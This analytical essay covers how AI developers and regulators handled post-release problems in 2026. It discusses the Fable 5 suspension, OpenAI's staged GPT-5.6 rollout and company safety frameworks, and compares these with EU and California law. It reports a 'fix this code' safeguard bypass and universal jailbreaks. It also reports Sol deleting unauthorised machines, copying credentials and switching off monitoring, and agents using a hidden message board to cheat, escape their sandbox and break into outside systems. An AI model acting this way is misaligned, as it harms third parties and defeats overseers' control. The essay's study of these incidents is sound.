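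The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the report, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes what she found. The researchers gave Fable code with known security holes. It refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Fable had to find a hole before it could write a patch, so an attacker could use the same request to look for holes to exploit.

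An early signal is worth acting on if it reveals a danger that wouldn't exist without the release. This one probably didn't, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same material. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost access to Fable could therefore have used many other models for this particular task.

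Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories argued that Fable wasn't uniquely good at finding flaws and that the controls took a useful tool from defenders while Chinese models kept improving. Moussouris said the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence, because defenders need this kind of help.

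Moussouris did her review at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models. But Stamos also read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose.

The government's first step is easier to defend than the length of the suspension. A large technology company had told officials that the safeguards on a powerful new model had failed, and they couldn't immediately know how badly. If the bypass had worked on every kind of request, each day of delay could have caused irreversible harm. But by the evening of the directive, Anthropic had established that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, and Fable still stayed off for 19 days. Axios also reported that officials were concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, which tests of the bypass couldn't have settled.

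During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the technique, but the new classifier does block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as she predicted.

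On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of named US organisations, while the public still couldn't use Fable. Mythos 5 is the more dangerous of the two models and has fewer safeguards. Restoring it first makes sense if officials trusted a list of users more than they trusted classifiers.

### Thirteen days with about 20 customers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the largest called Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI didn't think this arrangement should become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. It agreed because it expected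 cooperation to be the fastest route to a full release.

Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have a new model, without a law or a process.

Outsiders had used GPT-5.6 before the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes one executive who had been testing it for months and another who described losing access. The government's request may therefore have shrunk an existing group of testers instead of creating a new one.

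OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether honest customers could still finish their work. When a classifier flags an answer as possibly harmful, the system can pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation. Such checks sometimes delay or block legitimate security work, and OpenAI hoped feedback would help it reduce these errors before the wider release.

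A group of 20 partners can show only roughly whether the safeguards disrupt essential work. If they did so at one customer in ten, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 was affected. The group was even less suited to showing whether the safeguards prevent misuse, because vetted partners seldom attempt attacks. Evidence on misuse had to come from hired testers, who didn't need a preview to do their work.

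The Commerce Department approved the wider release after more government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, but did not list them.

### What changed between the two system cards

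OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the full release, and they differ most clearly on cybersecurity. The July version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a "more conservative approach", in which Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose requests Sol blocks can easily retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI had hoped to use the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks, but it launched with strict safeguards and promised to loosen them later. It's unclear how much of the tenfold increase dates from the 13-day preview.

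Some of the additional blocking probably falls on harmless requests, so a tenfold increase doesn't necessarily catch ten times as many attackers. Both cards report results from a deliberately difficult test, in which OpenAI's monitors flagged 81.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples in June and 80.6% in July, missing about one in five both times. OpenAI also found that the model that makes the final judgement performed about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5.

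The July card adds results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each one before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer than the institute's testers, who could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules.

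The US government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable over a narrow bypass, although no tester had found a universal one. Four weeks later it let OpenAI release GPT-5.6, even though testers had repeatedly found universal bypasses. OpenAI had patched the known techniques by then, and Anthropic's model was new to the public when the Amazon report arrived. Still, developers could learn little from the two decisions about what would stop their next release.

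The cards agree that Sol went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did in simulated coding work. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. The monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring.

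In one case OpenAI described, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and stopped programs running on them. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without the user's authorisation to keep a job running.

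OpenAI suspects that the cause was partly Sol's greater persistence, which also makes it more useful. The company stressed that such behaviour was still rare and advised people to supervise the model during long tasks. The July card repeats this account almost unchanged. OpenAI knew about the increase before the preview and released the model anyway, so it didn't use the preview to hold the model back over this fault. The fault may have been too rare to justify doing so, but neither card gives the rate at which OpenAI would have stopped the release.

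### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI's own staff were already using these models, and internal use can cause harm outside the company. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. The most serious case began in tests of cybersecurity skills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a group of models set up a hidden message board and used it throughout May and June to share ideas for cheating. They eventually escaped the test environment and reached the internet.

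Staff discovered that escape and cleaned up the affected system. Two days later the agents escaped again, but nobody noticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model among those involved, and reports that they also reached customers' systems at other companies.

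OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July. If the message board dates from early May, the company took about 11 weeks to understand what was happening. The first escape was an early warning, but staff treated it as a damaged computer to repair. Pausing the tests until they knew how the agents had got out would probably have prevented the second escape.

Limiting the number of customers would have made no difference here. One of the models had no customers, yet its victims were outside OpenAI. For agents that can reach the internet, a rollout begins when the developer's own staff first run them.

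OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 11 days before it made the connection. The July card reports that OpenAI had never seen Sol take a level 4 action, meaning one that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. But that finding came from coding work, so it was weak evidence about behavior in cybersecurity tests, where the agents had set up their message board. The models that attacked Hugging Face also ran with weaker safeguards than customers get, so the incident doesn't show that the public version would do the same.

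In another case, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language programming forum, and made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI replied that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases. Outsiders can't reliably measure detection times while the developer decides which cases to reveal.

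OpenAI did once pause internal use of an unreleased model, built for long tasks, after incidents of such behaviour. It then rebuilt its safety system, turning the incidents into tests and monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result isn't. An OpenAI employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi considered it a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own work.

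This is a clear example of a developer acting on its own early signal even though this meant some sacrifice. The sacrifice was smaller than it would have been for a product, because no customers lost access and so competitors had no opening to win them over. OpenAI doesn't appear to have delayed a public release because of the May and June incidents, unless they contributed to its September decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

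With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which required significant computing power. This could help OpenAI detect such behaviour sooner in customers' agents.

The same question about holds arises with the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. Each company had found them while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause, and neither has publicly linked a delayed release to the discovery.

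### The range of possible corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sets out what a developer can do after discovering a problem. It draws on incident response in cybersecurity and describes increasingly severe restrictions, up to complete withdrawal. Several of the cases above fit its categories.

| What the developer restricts | Example |
|---|---|
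| Who can use the model | Access to Mythos 5 for named US organisations from 26 June |
| How often people can use it | Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat |
| What the model can do | The new classifier on Fable 5 |
| What people may use it for | X's rule against undressing real people in images |
| Whether anyone can use it | The suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June |

The paper recommends that developers keep control over access, which rules out publishing the weights. It also recommends that they have a dedicated team plan corrections in advance, and that they agree with business customers beforehand that a model may be changed or withdrawn at short notice. A developer without such plans may have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

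The Fable suspension shows why the preparation matters. Anthropic had no nationality checks in place, so it had to withdraw Fable from all users to comply with a restriction on some of them. It was better prepared to add a classifier, because its software already sent blocked requests to an older model and users could still get an answer.

After the suspension, Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how much capability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same, and high on the third, because it took three words. The June proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores or what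 total should stop a release, so it wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before releasing a model that has them. These frameworks generally set conditions for a release but do not require it to happen in stages.

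The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company can release a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

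OpenAI followed this procedure for GPT-5.6 and went slightly further by judging the safeguards separately at each stage. In June it found them "sufficient for the preview period", and in July it found them sufficient for release to everyone. Separate decisions are good practice because they give the company a chance to stop. But the framework doesn't require them, and the preview stage existed only because the government had asked for it.

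The framework also helps to explain why Sol's unrequested actions didn't delay its release. OpenAI treats the undermining of safeguards as a "research category", meaning that it studies the problem but hasn't set a level that would trigger safeguards or a halt. A worse result in such a category leads to more research and is described in the system card. In 2025 OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but it didn't set a numerical threshold for that either.

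Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies its main check at general availability. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must approve a written argument that the risk is acceptable before making the model available to everyone. This leaves room for a smaller preview before the approval. The 2025 framework is vague about who gives that approval, naming only "the appropriate corporate governance body".

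Anthropic used to have the firmest promise to stop. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the weaker Version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic would delay mainly if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that pausing alone while less careful competitors continue might not make the world safer. That is a serious argument, but the promise now depends on Anthropic's own judgement of where it stands against competitors.

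Anthropic made more specific promises after the Fable suspension. It will give government partners earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release. It didn't promise to wait if they object. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed their severity. This is among the strongest wording from any developer, since it specifies both a signal and a response. But Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then much of the time to respond may have passed.

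### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a written duty to hold back a release. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, they must restrict the model's release, hold it back, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". No company framework states the duty to stop as plainly or applies it as clearly to models already on sale.

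The code also mentions staged access, but only as one example of a suitable safeguard. A developer might limit access to vetted users at first, or widen it gradually depending on what monitoring shows after launch. A signatory can instead choose other safeguards and release to everyone on the first day.

The main weakness is that each company defines its own acceptable level of risk. A developer with a lenient definition can comply with the code and never hold back a model. However, the EU's AI Office can challenge that definition, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. The Fable directive relied on a similar American power, but the European one comes from a statute written for AI, which defines a procedure and allows for appeal.

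California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's only requirement about release decisions is that the framework describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". It is the vaguest of the legal texts because it doesn't require a staged release, sets no risk threshold and leaves the company to say who decides.

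SB 53 still matters because it lets a court enforce a company's voluntary promises. If a company writes that it will pause at a certain attack rate and then doesn't, it breaks the law. But this also gives companies a reason to commit to less in writing, because a framework that promises "appropriate" measures is hard to violate.

Both regimes require companies to report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, from when the company learns that its model was involved. These deadlines limit how long a company can keep an incident from the authorities, but they don't speed up detection because they start only once the company knows about the incident. In the case of OpenAI's message board, a 15-day deadline counted from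 20 July would have started after about 11 weeks of activity.

The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, while the thousands of edits to a programming forum probably wouldn't, even though they were an earlier and less harmful sign of the same fault.
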